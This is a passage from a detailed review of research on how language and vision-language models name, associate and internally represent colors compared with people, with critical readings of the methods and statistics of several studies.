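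Instruction tuning might improve the scores without teaching a model anything about color. A base model continues a text, and a prompt that ends with a request not to explain the answer could plausibly continue with another instruction instead of a color name. Imel and Zaslavsky first repeated the prompt up to ten times until a model gave an allowed name, but only Llama 3.3 70B produced usable answers that way. They then reduced the problem by using the probabilities of the 14 names instead of written answers. Even then, a base model that doesn't treat the prompt as a question may favor whichever color words are common in text, in which case its low score would be weak evidence of where it draws boundaries.

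Imel and Zaslavsky found some evidence on this by giving the naming test to a series of copies of the Olmo 2 32B base model that its developers published from different points in training. In the first stage, the model learned from up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its agreement with English improved only slightly, toward the end. The second stage used a smaller, curated collection of 843 billion tokens, including academic texts and examples of instructions. Agreement jumped after just 1,000 steps of this stage.

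Such a quick change suggests that the model had already learned much of which codes go with which words, and that the new data trained it to use this knowledge to answer a question. However, the second stage mixed instructions with other high-quality text, so the instructions may not account for the whole change. Adding only one kind of data at a time could separate their effects.

### English words with another language's boundaries

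Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, when given images, and the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B both failed to reproduce the English system, but their categories were still fairly orderly. Their mode maps resembled that of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language and one of the 110 languages in the World Color Survey (WCS). This surprised Imel and Zaslavsky, since the models can have been trained on very little Mayoruna text. They suggest that these models may have a general bias toward human-like color categories, even though the models don't draw the English boundaries.

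This is possible, but a resemblance to one language out of 110 is weak evidence for it. About six in ten of Carlsson and colleagues' artificial naming systems were also reasonably close to some WCS language, so a model with a few compact categories could resemble a human language by chance. A stronger test would be to rotate the models' systems around the hue circle, as Regier, Kay and Khetarpal did with real languages, and check whether the resemblance disappears. Imel and Zaslavsky applied that test to the systems that emerged in their separate iterated-learning experiment.

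The resemblance does not help an English-speaking user. A model that uses English words with boundaries like those of Mayoruna would misname many colors, and the user could not tell from the words alone that anything was wrong.

### Reading a code and seeing a color

A model can name #00A7A7 without seeing the color. It could have learned from web pages that codes with no red and equal amounts of green and blue tend to appear near words like "teal". A test with codes therefore measures both whether the model can interpret the code and whether it draws boundaries where people do.

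Agreement dropped when colors were given as CIELAB coordinates, which shows how much the first ability matters. Our blue-green chip is about (62, −35, −10) in CIELAB. The drop occurred in all four models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested this way (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), and they note that the earlier experiments with GPT models had the same problem.

This result doesn't show that the models lack color categories. A model with a consistent boundary for green could in principle convert the coordinates to sRGB and give the same name as before. But the conversion takes several steps of arithmetic, and the prompt allowed only a single name with no explanation, so the models had no room to work through them. A person given only the numbers (62, −35, −10) would probably fail too, even though they know what green looks like.

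Imel and Zaslavsky found that putting "rgb=" in front of the sRGB numbers could improve a model's answers, and they used this version of the prompt for the Olmo training history. The main test didn't include this label, so some of its errors may come from models failing to interpret the numbers as red, green and blue values.

With images, a model does not have to interpret a color code. Eight instruction-tuned models also received the chips as colored squares. Those that already did well with text did not agree any better with English color naming when given images. The cutoff for doing well was a complexity of about 3 bits, equivalent to eight equally common names with sharp boundaries.

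These models may have already learned from text everything that vision could teach them about color names, but the images may have failed to help for other reasons. A model's image-processing component might lose some of the exact color. The squares and the codes also contained the same sRGB values, so any error in converting the paper chips to sRGB would limit both scores. The models also had to choose from the same 14 names in both cases.

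The earlier paper provides some further evidence that the models learned about color mostly from text. The researchers asked the GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli are, including colors, musical pitches and tastes. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was higher than the average of the earlier models by 0.15 for colors and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. GPT-4's developers had trained it on images as well as text, but images can hardly teach pitch or taste. The researchers attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

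A model that can name color codes is useful to a web designer who wants a name for #00A7A7. But a customer looking for green curtains is more likely to depend on photographs, where lighting, shadows and fabric all affect the color. Even if a model names codes as people do, it may not name the curtains as the customer would.

### Names missing from the list

Imel and Zaslavsky's list of 14 names has neither "turquoise" nor "teal", so no model could make GPT-4's error on turquoise in their test. A model with the same tendency would have had to answer "green" or "blue", and could have scored well on those chips even if it overused "turquoise" in conversation.

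The list is reasonable for comparing mode maps because it comes from the most common answers of Lindsey and Brown's speakers. But those speakers named the chips freely, while the models had to choose from 14 words, a limit they don't face in ordinary use. A more natural test would leave the answer open. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* did this with images, asking for a simple color name in everyday language.

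The missing names are concentrated around our blue-green chip in color space. Mylonas and colleagues identified nine names that American English speakers need for bluish colors: light blue, sky blue, blue, navy blue, teal, dark teal, cyan, turquoise and aqua. Of these, only "blue" is on Imel and Zaslavsky's list. When Mylonas and colleagues applied their statistical model of human color naming to a Munsell chart, it assigned 18 single-word names, including "turquoise" and "teal".

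A list of mostly basic color terms may also be an easy test. Mylonas and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate translations of color names from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). Translations of basic terms averaged 0.98, and those of other color names averaged 0.71. These ratings come from people, not models, but they suggest that basic terms have unusually consistent meanings. A model could plausibly learn where "yellow" applies and still be unreliable with "mustard".

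In the GPT experiments, the comparison between people and models was more equal because both chose from the same list of names, but GPT-4 wrote that list. The list was reasonable, since eleven of its English names were among the 15 that English-speaking participants most often gave as basic colors. Still, people might have grouped the chips differently with their own words.

### Newer models and other languages

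The evidence on naming from color codes covers only models released by early 2025, such as Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 and Olmo 2 32B. The Russian evidence covers only models up to the GPT-4 generation. Size and training made a large difference among the 39 models, so the leading models of late 2026 may name colors considerably better than these results suggest.

Mylonas and colleagues tested a slightly newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, in August and September 2025. They asked it to translate 138 color names between American English, British English, French and Greek, and from each of these into Himba, and to give the best sRGB values for its translations. This task runs from words to colors, the reverse of a naming test, so it can show whether the model's best example of a word is right, but not where the word stops applying. Even if the model gave a good example of Greek *galazio* (light blue), we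 wouldn't know which blues it would call *ble*.

The test revealed a large gap between languages. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently failed to translate Himba color names into other languages, so Mylonas and colleagues dropped Himba as a source language. They point out that English Wikipedia has 7.1 million articles and Greek Wikipedia has 235,000, but there is no Himba Wikipedia. A model that learns color names from text has almost nothing to learn from in an unwritten language, and every language in the WCS was unwritten at the time of the survey.

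In more recent multilingual work, researchers have studied other questions. Loyola and colleagues, for example, examined how models represent color descriptions internally. Russian therefore seems to be the only language besides English in which researchers have compared, chip by chip, a language model's names for coded colors with those native speakers use.

The results on input formats could also differ for newer models, many of which can work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models could convert CIELAB coordinates to sRGB before naming the color. Repeating Imel and Zaslavsky's test with such steps allowed would help separate errors in reading the coordinates from real differences in category boundaries.

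## How vision-language models name the colors they are shown

A vision-language model can name a color from a picture, without being given a color code. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* describes itself as the first systematic study of how such models name colors. Its abstract mentions five models, but its tables cover six: GLM4.1V, InternVL, JanusPro, MiniCPM-V 4.5, Molmo and Qwen2.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier and have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the larger models that most people use today.

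### Accuracy on easy and hard colors

The researchers showed each model the chips and told it to answer with one common word, without modifiers such as "light" or "dark". They then compared the answers with the human data for the 111 easiest chips, which come from a 1995 study by Sturges and Whitfield, and with the two computer models of human naming for all 330, called NICE and Benavente. The table shows how often each model's answer matched:

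| Model | People (111 chips) | NICE (330 chips) | Benavente (330 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo 7B | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro 7B | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 65% | 65% |

The paper's text gives narrower ranges, 94% to 98% for the 111 chips and 70% to 83% for all 330, which don't cover the two weakest models.

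The 330 chips include the 111 easy ones, so the other 219 are harder than the drop suggests. If NICE gives the easy chips the same names as people do, GLM4.1V matched NICE on only about two thirds of the other 219, and Qwen2.5 on a little over half.

The easy chips are close to the best examples of their categories, so a misplaced boundary affects them much less than it affects chips between categories. In *Psychophysical Measurements to Model Intercolor Regions of Color-Naming Space*, Párraga, Benavente and colleagues found that people's boundary regions are much less defined than expected, and that samples near the best examples are not enough to locate these regions.

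The scores on all 330 chips reflect boundaries better, but they depend on how well the references describe people. To build one of these references, Parraga and Akbarinia (2016), in *NICE*, asked 17 native English speakers to adjust the color of a square until it was midway between two color names, such as green and blue. They then fitted a rounded region of color space to each category. Settings varied about 1.3 times as much between trials by the same person as they did between people. At medium lightness, the settings for the midpoint between green and blue seemed to gather around two points, possibly because people see turquoise as a separate category between green and blue.

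Scoring a model against NICE requires a single name for each chip, even in this region, so a model can lose a point for an answer many people would give. The Benavente reference has a further weakness because, according to Parraga and Akbarinia, it assumes that boundaries lie roughly midway between best examples and interpolates some of the boundaries' properties.

Each vision-language model's scores against the two references differ by at most 4 percentage points, so the drop probably doesn't come from a quirk of one reference. But the paper has no scores for individual people against the same references. If an ordinary English speaker would match NICE on 85% of the chips, Molmo's 82% would be close to human performance.

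### Free naming

In their main experiment, the researchers let the models use any everyday color name. They showed each model 957 colors, 100 times each, as plain squares. The colors came from a multilingual color thesaurus that drew on an online survey by the webcomic XKCD.

All the models shared 21 names, which made up 68% of their answers. These are the eleven basic color terms of English plus beige, coral, lavender, magenta, maroon, olive, peach, tan, teal and turquoise. The paper contrasts these 21 names with the eleven basic categories found in human studies. The longer list doesn't show that the models differ from people, though, because people who can answer freely also use many names beyond the basic terms.

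The models differed in how often they used the common names. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM used them for more than 88% of their answers, and Qwen2.5 and JanusPro for only about half. Most of the other names were basic terms with a modifier rather than separate words such as "crimson". For example, GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue".

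The researchers concluded that a richer vocabulary comes at the cost of consistency. They counted the names that each model gave to at least one color in a certain share of the 100 responses:

| Model | At least 50% of responses | At least 80% | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 48 names | 39 | 29 |
| JanusPro 7B | 37 | 16 | 2 |
| Molmo 7B | 34 | 15 | 8 |
| GLM4.1V 9B | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 24 | 22 | 20 |
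| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 9 | 2 |

JanusPro and MiniCPM fit the conclusion that models with richer vocabularies use them less consistently. Almost none of JanusPro's 37 names pass the strictest test, while 20 of MiniCPM's 24 do. InternVL3 doesn't fit, because it has the most names at every level of strictness, even though about 40% of its answers fall outside the common set. A model can evidently have a rich vocabulary and use it consistently, so the trade-off is at most a tendency among these six models. Each model also ran at its own default temperature, which may explain some of the differences.

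The paper calls the consistently named colors "foci", but they are not quite focal colors in the usual sense. A model that hardly varies its answers could name a color the same way 100 times even if that color lies at the edge of a category.

In all the models, "green" covered the widest range of hues, and "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ones. The researchers measured hue as an angle in HSV, which rearranges sRGB values into hue, saturation and brightness. Equal angles in HSV don't look equally different. For example, a 15-degree HSV turn from pure blue toward green produces more than twice as large a difference in CIELAB as one from pure green toward blue. Colors named "green" may therefore look more alike than their hue angles suggest.

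The researchers also estimated how much each of the three HSV dimensions contributes to the choice of name. For the common names, hue accounted for 58% to 74% of the total, depending on the model. Brightness accounted for 31% in Qwen2.5 and at most 16% in the others. The exact shares are doubtful because the researchers divided hue into 20 steps but saturation and brightness into only 10, which tends to inflate hue's share. But the steps were the same for every model, so they can't explain why Qwen2.5 differs from the rest.

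A model's color names depend partly on its language component, not only on the part that processes images. The paper compares four versions of InternVL that have the same image component but language models of different sizes. The common names made up 73% of answers with a language model of 1 billion parameters, 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion, so naming didn't change steadily with size. The share of "brown" fell from 10% in the smallest version to 3% in the 8-billion one.

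### Nine other languages

The researchers also translated the prompt into nine other languages and counted the names that all the models used. The models shared 22 names in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 each in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 each in French, Japanese and Korean. The researchers attribute the differences to training data, which they think favors English and Chinese. As evidence, they note that Spanish has about twice as many shared names as the closely related Italian, Portuguese and French.

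However, a list of color names that all the models use can't be longer than the smallest vocabulary among them. If five models each used the same 20 Italian color names and the sixth used only 7, the list would have at most 7. The paper acknowledges that the count depends on which models are included and falls when one of them is less proficient in a language. The choice of models probably also favored Chinese, because Chinese developers made five of the six.

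The lists suggest that this is a serious problem. The Italian one includes *verde acqua* (aqua green) but not *verde* (green), and *azzurro* (light blue) but not *blu* (blue). The German and French lists also lack the plain words for green, *grün* and *vert*. Yet green was the color the models mentioned most often in Italian and French, and the second most often in German. Most of the models must know these words, so at least one probably answered in another language or in an unexpected form. The frequencies also need some caution, because the top five in Italian add up to more than 200% and so can't be simple shares of single-color answers.

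Training data may still be the underlying cause, since a model trained on little Italian text will probably name colors poorly in Italian. But the counts can't show how well a typical model does. To measure that, researchers would need to report each model's vocabulary separately. They would also need native speakers' names for the same colors, because even a model with a full Italian vocabulary could put the border between *azzurro* and *blu* in the wrong place.

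### The effect of the object

To test whether a model's name for a color depends on the object, the researchers rendered 3D images of simple shapes and everyday items, including a mug, a sofa and a teddy bear, in each of the 957 colors.

Qwen2.5 used the 21 common names in 55% of its answers about flat squares but 90% of those about objects. InternVL3 added a modifier such as "light" in about 54% of its answers about sofas and 6.4% of those about cubes. It could therefore call the same color "light green" on a sofa and "green" on a cube.

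These two answers are compatible, so the percentages show that the models change their wording, not that they misname colors. Shading may also contribute, because a sofa has folds and shadows that a cube lacks. Even so, the results give good reason not to assume that a model will name the color of curtains as it names the color of chips. A store's search tool that looks for the exact phrase "light green" might find a sofa and miss a matching footstool.

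### Which color a word brings to mind

Picking the color that a word brings to mind is a different task from naming a color. Someone who thinks of apples as green will still call a ripe tomato red. Similarly, a model could choose an unusual color for "apple" and still draw the boundary between red and green exactly where people do.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, studied these associations with a board game in which players match words to colors on a grid of 480. They analyzed answers from 316 people, after excluding 9 who reported color blindness. Each person saw 15 of 100 words, which ranged from "banana" to "hope". They also tested 162 CLIP-type models, and counted the color that best matched a word as the model's answer.

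To decide whether an answer was human-like, they measured its distance from people's average answer, taking into account how widely people's answers varied in each direction:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the position of the chosen color, μ is the average position of people's choices, and Σ describes their spread. An answer failed if D was above about 2.45. If people's choices formed a simple bell-shaped cloud, about 5% of them would fail. When the researchers compared each person with the others, the actual rates were 11% to 20%. The table gives these rates along with those of three families of models:

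| Type of word | People | OpenAI design (94 models) | SigLIP (30 models) | MobileCLIP (10 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11% | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| Animals | 16% | 21% | 13% | 9% |
| Plants | 13% | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| Minerals | 15% | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Environment | 16% | 31% | 18% | 19% |
| Subjective | 19% | 26% | 18% | 13% |
| Pop culture | 20% | 29% | 19% | 21% |

The largest family failed more often than people on five of the seven types of word, but SigLIP and MobileCLIP failed less often than people on most types. Their lower failure rates, like naming scores above the human level, may only mean that their answers vary less than people's. The test is also lenient where people disagree widely, because it accepts a large range of colors in those cases.

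The models did much worse when the researchers compared the average of each model's five best colors with the average of people's answers, with failure rates of 21% to 71% across model families. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues take this as a sign that the models miss people's secondary associations, such as green for apples. But the test compares only averages, so it can't show which secondary colors are missing. Both tests also ignore lightness, which is most of the difference between orange and brown.

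### The default to blue

For 11 of the 16 subjective words, including "rage", "hope" and "happiness", the models most often chose the same cell, the grayest on the board. The researchers describe this as a default to blue because they had divided the board into eight colors, none of which was gray, and the cell fell in the blue region. The default matches people's most frequent choice for "peace" and "relax".

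The same cell was the most frequent choice for "apple" and "toad". This may exaggerate the problem, because a cell chosen by only a few models can be the most frequent choice when many others choose slightly different reds. In an earlier pilot with one CLIP model and six people, *Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2025) found that the model preferred greenish colors for "apple" while people preferred red. This counted as a mismatch, although many apples are green.

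The researchers also gave the models 16 inputs with no associated color, such as numbers, made-up words and random strings. Of the 162 models, 45 mostly chose the gray cell, 44 favored some other color, and 73 showed no consistent preference. (Another passage in the paper sorts the models into four groups and gives different shares.) If a model favors green for meaningless inputs, its choice of green for "grass" is weak evidence that it has learned the color of grass. Tests of color associations should therefore include meaningless words, as this one did.

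Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also found that models trained on carefully filtered collections of images and captions tended to be closer to people than those trained on large, less filtered ones. They conclude that the quality of the data matters more than its quantity. This is plausible, but they compared existing models rather than training new ones that differed only in their data. All the MobileCLIP models, for example, were trained on filtered collections, so their good results could come from the data or from their design. Only three models were trained on the oldest collections, which produced some of the worst results.

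The human sample also limits the findings. Most participants were Spanish speakers, most were under 30, and more were male than female. The researchers included "tractor" because of a popular Spanish song about a yellow one, and most participants chose yellow. A model that chooses another color may have seen little about the song. Agreement within each group was about the same across ages and genders, but two groups can each agree internally and still choose different colors.

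### Color ratings and charts

In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate the strength of association between each of 71 colors and each of 70 concepts, and compared the ratings with those of about 700 American undergraduates.

Given colors as hex codes, GPT-4 produced ratings that correlated with people's at 0.71 on average. A version that accepts images reached 0.76 with colored squares and 0.80 with both squares and codes. The average ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93, so GPT-4 was fairly close to the human level but still below it.

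The results also offer another explanation for the trouble with abstract words. GPT-4 matched people well on "love" but poorly on "greed", and well on "lion" but poorly on "bird". It did better on concepts that people associated with a few particular colors. Once the researchers accounted for this, whether a concept was abstract made no clear difference. This pattern can't fully explain the gray answers for "rage", which people tend to associate with red. The type of model probably also matters, because OpenCLIP, a model of the kind used in the board-game study, had an average correlation of only 0.37.

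Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4's ratings were useful by using them to choose colors for bar charts with four unlabeled bars. They asked 93 students to match four concepts to the bars. The students were right 81% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In an earlier study with the same concepts, a different group was right 66% of the time with colors based on human ratings.

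GPT-4's colors may have been easier to interpret, but the earlier group took part online in spring 2020, during the COVID pandemic, and the researchers caution that people may have been less attentive then. A fair comparison would randomly assign students from the same group to the two sets of colors. A chart also doesn't need precise color associations. Almost any orange and purple will distinguish carrots from eggplants, so GPT-4 can choose good colors for a chart without drawing the boundaries of orange or purple where people do.

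## Whether color is organized inside the models as it is in people

A model's color names show where its boundaries are, but not how it arranges colors internally. Researchers study this arrangement by looking at the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes between input and answer. If two colors produce similar lists, the model represents them as similar.

### How names and arrangement can come apart

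Suppose that six chips run from green to blue and that a model represents each with two numbers. The first is the chip's position in the row, from 1 to 6. The second alternates between 0 and 30 and has nothing to do with color. If the model calls a chip "green" when the first number is below 3.5 and "blue" otherwise, it names all six chips as English speakers do. But the distances between its internal states depend almost entirely on the second number. The first chip is 4 units from the fifth and about 30 from the second. The Spearman correlation between these distances and the chips' distances along the row is only 0.20.

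Researchers can still find the color information in such a model with a linear probe, a formula that predicts a property such as a chip's hue from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. A probe can give the irrelevant number a weight of zero, but measures of representational alignment count every number, so the same model can do very well with a probe and poorly on alignment. Poor alignment need not be a fault, since the irrelevant number does no harm if it doesn't affect which name the model chooses.

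Conversely, a model with a human-like arrangement of colors can still put a boundary in a different place. Some image models produce no words, so they could arrange colors exactly as people do without having a naming system.

### Early results

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, had learned anything about the arrangement of colors from text alone. They put color words into simple sentences about objects and averaged each model's internal states for each word. They then compared how similar these averages were for 18 common color words with the CIELAB distances between the colors that Lindsey and Brown's speakers called by those words.

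Color similarities in BERT and ELECTRA weakly matched those in CIELAB, a color space based on human perception. Kendall's correlation, which compares how two tables rank the same items, was 0.24 in BERT's best layer and 0.23 in ELECTRA's. Given two pairs of colors, BERT and CIELAB therefore agree on which pair is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger versions of BERT matched better than smaller ones. Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched less well, probably because such phrases give little information about what the color looks like.

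A linear probe did much better. It explained about three quarters of the variation in the chips' CIELAB coordinates, beyond what it could explain with shuffled coordinates. The human data may account for much of this success, even though the result looks like the six-chip example. To represent a chip, Abdou and colleagues averaged the internal states of all the words that the 51 speakers had used for it. A chip that most people called green and a few called blue therefore had a state close to that of "green" but shifted slightly toward "blue". Even if the researchers had replaced the internal states of the 18 words with arbitrary lists of numbers, a probe might have recovered which names people had used for a chip, and so roughly what color it was. Counts of neighboring words, which involve no language model, scored 0.70 to 0.72, only slightly below the models. The probe is therefore weak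 evidence of what the models had learned about color.

Later models did far better when researchers simply asked them how similar colors were. GPT-4 achieved the 91.4% matching rate mentioned earlier in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 reached only 11.8%, although its ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with people's and many of its wrong matches were between similar colors. GPT-4 received the colors as hex codes, but it can't simply have been measuring distances between the codes, since sRGB distances gave a matching rate of 5.4%. The rate was slightly lower when researchers instead gave colored patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

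These ratings are answers to prompts, however, and OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's internal states, so they can't show how GPT-4 arranges colors internally.

The early results for vision networks were worse. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, showed 100 people two pairs of colors at a time and asked which pair was more alike. They checked how often the pair most people chose was also the pair whose colors were closer together inside each network. Random guessing would match the majority's choice half the time.

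| Method | Agreement with most people |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained to classify images | 46.5% |
| Convolutional network trained to classify images | 56.5% |
| Convolutional network trained to imitate artistic styles | 66% |
| Wavelet formula (breaks an image into patterns of different sizes) | 71% |
| Distance in a color space based on human vision | 73% |

The first two networks did not do significantly better than guessing. But the researchers had chosen 140 of the 200 color pairs because the convolutional network and the wavelet formula disagreed strongly about them. On comparisons that included at least one of the other 60 pairs, the convolutional network agreed with people 71% of the time and the wavelet formula 77%. On the rest, they agreed with people 41% and 67% of the time. The convolutional network would therefore do better with ordinary colors than the overall result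 suggests, although the transformer did poorly on both sets of comparisons.

### Color in the layers of six language models

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each computing new internal states from those of the previous layer. Abdou and colleagues had studied the layers of models that are old and small by today's standards. In October 2026, Loyola and colleagues published a more detailed study of six models released in 2023 and 2024. Five handle only text, and the sixth, PaliGemma 2 3B, also accepts images.

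The researchers gave the models written descriptions of colors, such as "dark green", and averaged the internal states over each description. They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the similarities among these states with the CIELAB distances among the colors people had described. Because the models never received the colors themselves, vague descriptions, such as the English "shark skin", which no model could place precisely, would also lower the score.

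With the full set of 4,677 English descriptions, agreement with CIELAB was highest somewhere in layers 0 to 6 and fell by about 80% by the last layer. However, CKA scores depend on the number of items. Loyola and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the five text models with samples of only 122 descriptions, to match the 122 Munsell chips they had also tested. The table shows the results of this matched test, along with the agreement between languages:

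| Model | CIELAB, highest | CIELAB, last layer | Languages, layer 0 | Languages, middle | Languages, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | – | – | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

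Agreement with CIELAB is low throughout. It still declines in the matched test, but by a third to two thirds instead of 80%. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the later layers prepare the model to predict the next word, which seldom depends on exactly how similar two colors are. They also found that agreement tended to be lower in layers where the internal states varied in fewer independent directions, which leaves less room for fine distinctions.

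The paper reports the highest agreement in "intermediate layers". In the matched test, though, Llama, Mistral and Qwen peak at layer 0, which holds the numbers stored for each word or piece of a word before the model combines them. There, two descriptions get similar averages mainly because they share words. For example, "dark green" and "light green" have similar averages because both contain "green", and they also describe similar colors. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared words rather than from anything the model has computed about color.

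Word overlap might also explain another result. Descriptions with a basic color term, such as "bright red", had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", had peak scores of 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues describe this as a 3- to 4-fold difference, though the ratios in their data are mostly slightly above 4. They take the difference as a sign that models represent color similarity mainly when the text names a familiar category. But English has only eleven basic color terms, so descriptions that contain one share words far more often than descriptions that don't. Comparing only descriptions with no words in common, such as "teal" and "turquoise", would help separate these explanations.

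The researchers measured agreement between languages by comparing how a model arranges the same colors when people describe them in two different languages. This agreement is much higher than the agreement with CIELAB, but both are lower in the last layer than at layer 0. The decline isn't always steady. In Gemma 2 9B, agreement between languages drops to 0.13 halfway through the model and then recovers to 0.47. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn an arrangement of colors that is partly shared across languages but reflects how people write about colors more than how colors look.

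This is a reasonable reading of the later layers, where the languages still agree moderately after the models have processed the text. The high agreement at layer 0 may again come partly from wording, since languages borrow color words from one another. One Portuguese description in the data, for example, is "navy". Loyola and colleagues also warn against treating a CKA score as an absolute measure of how well a model represents perception, and use it mainly to compare layers.

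### Whether the arrangement predicts performance

Loyola and colleagues also claim that layers whose arrangement is closer to CIELAB are better at color tasks. They trained linear probes on the states in different layers to do six tasks, such as telling warm colors from cool ones. On that task, the best probes were 96.7% accurate for Mistral (layer 6), 95.0% for Llama (layer 4) and 90.8% for Qwen (layer 2).

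In the paper's matched test, agreement with CIELAB is highest at layer 0 for Mistral, Llama and Qwen. This conflicts with the paper's claim that Mistral's accuracy and its agreement with CIELAB peak at the same layer. The probes do show that a model can hold very usable color information in an arrangement that looks little like CIELAB. A probe only needs to detect the word "red" to classify "bright red" as warm.

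The main statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.70 between CKA and accuracy across Llama's layers (p = 0.035). This was one of 120 correlations, one for each combination of four measures of agreement, five tasks and six model-dataset pairs. Fifteen (12.5%) were statistically significant, whereas we would expect about 6 by chance if agreement and accuracy were unrelated. But the tests are not independent, because many of them use the same layers and similar tasks, so a single chance pattern could produce several significant results.

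The correlations averaged 0.38 in absolute value, not far above the 0.29 or so expected for unrelated quantities measured across nine layers. Nine is an estimate, based on the reported correlation of 0.70 with a p-value of 0.035. Agreement and accuracy also both tend to fall toward the last layers, and any two quantities that fall with depth will correlate. But nine layers are too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably, so the lack of significance in the other 105 tests doesn't show that there is none. The claim is plausible but not established. Researchers could test it properly by changing the arrangement in one layer and seeing whether performance changes.

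### Graded categories in image encoders

An image encoder is the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. In July 2026, Igali and Shamoi tested eleven of them against a human reference called COLIBRI, a set of 86 color categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. A color can belong partly to a category, and its degree of membership is the product of its degrees of membership in the category's hue, saturation level and intensity level. For example, a color with a membership of 0.5 in green hue, 0.8 in medium saturation and 1 in medium intensity has a membership of 0.4 in the category for green of medium saturation and intensity.

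The encoders were trained in four ways. Some learned to match images with captions, and others to assign images to labeled classes. The other two kinds learned without labels. DINOv2 encoders learned to represent different views of the same image similarly, and masked autoencoders learned to fill in missing parts of images.

To test whether the encoders form the same categories as people, Igali and Shamoi used an algorithm to group the chips by the encoders' internal states, then compared the groups with COLIBRI's categories. All eleven encoders scored between 0.27 and 0.36 on the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), but these scores were too uncertain to distinguish one kind of training from another.

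The two masked autoencoders agreed with COLIBRI more than the other encoders did, after controlling for CIELAB distances. When chips were drawn as shaded spheres, their partial correlations with COLIBRI were 0.47 and 0.46, and the highest among the other encoders was 0.28. With flat patches, the lead was smaller, at 0.40 against 0.30. The masked autoencoders were also the only encoders whose agreement with COLIBRI didn't fall toward their last layers.

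Igali and Shamoi suggest that filling in missing pixels forces a network to keep exact colors, while classifying objects or matching captions lets it discard them. This is plausible, but the result may also depend on using COLIBRI as the reference. COLIBRI calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of a pixel's red, green and blue values, so a network might agree with it because the network preserves those values well. Controlling for CIELAB distances doesn't rule this out, so a control for distances in red, green and blue would be useful. Igali and Shamoi also acknowledge that the encoders differ in size and training data.

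In a second test, with photographs, Igali and Shamoi trained probes to name the colors of the main object and the background. The encoders trained on captions were 12 to 14 percentage points better at the object's color than at the background's. The masked autoencoders did about equally well on both and were the best at background colors. A search tool given a shopper's photograph of green curtains on a white wall has to represent green as the color of the curtains. For that task, an encoder that is worse at matching graded categories of single colors could be more useful.

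Another comparison gives a different ranking. A 2025 study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human similarity ratings of 93 colors and found that only CLIP models matched people in fine detail, according to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026). In Igali and Shamoi's test, the CLIP models were well behind the masked autoencoders. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used similarity ratings, whereas Igali and Shamoi used color categories, and the two studies also scored the models differently. There is not yet a good basis for calling one kind of training the most human-like for color in general.

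Ehab and colleagues studied very small color differences. For 18 reference colors at four levels of saturation, they tested whether the colors an encoder places closest to the reference are also the ones people can't easily tell from it. Among about 50 encoders, the best overlap was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and encoders trained without labels generally did better than the rest. The researchers describe taking 250 colors that people can't easily tell from the reference and 250 that they can, then picking the 250 that the encoder places closest to the reference. But picking 250 at random would give an average overlap of about 0.33, which is higher than the best encoder's score. Until someone explains this, the scores are poor evidence about how the encoders compare with people.

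### Color categories in a network trained to recognize objects

If color categories come only from language, a network that has never processed a color word should not have them. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers replaced its last layer and trained only the new one to sort colored text into classes, each covering a narrow band of hues. They then tested the network on all the hues between these bands to see where it switched from one class to the next.

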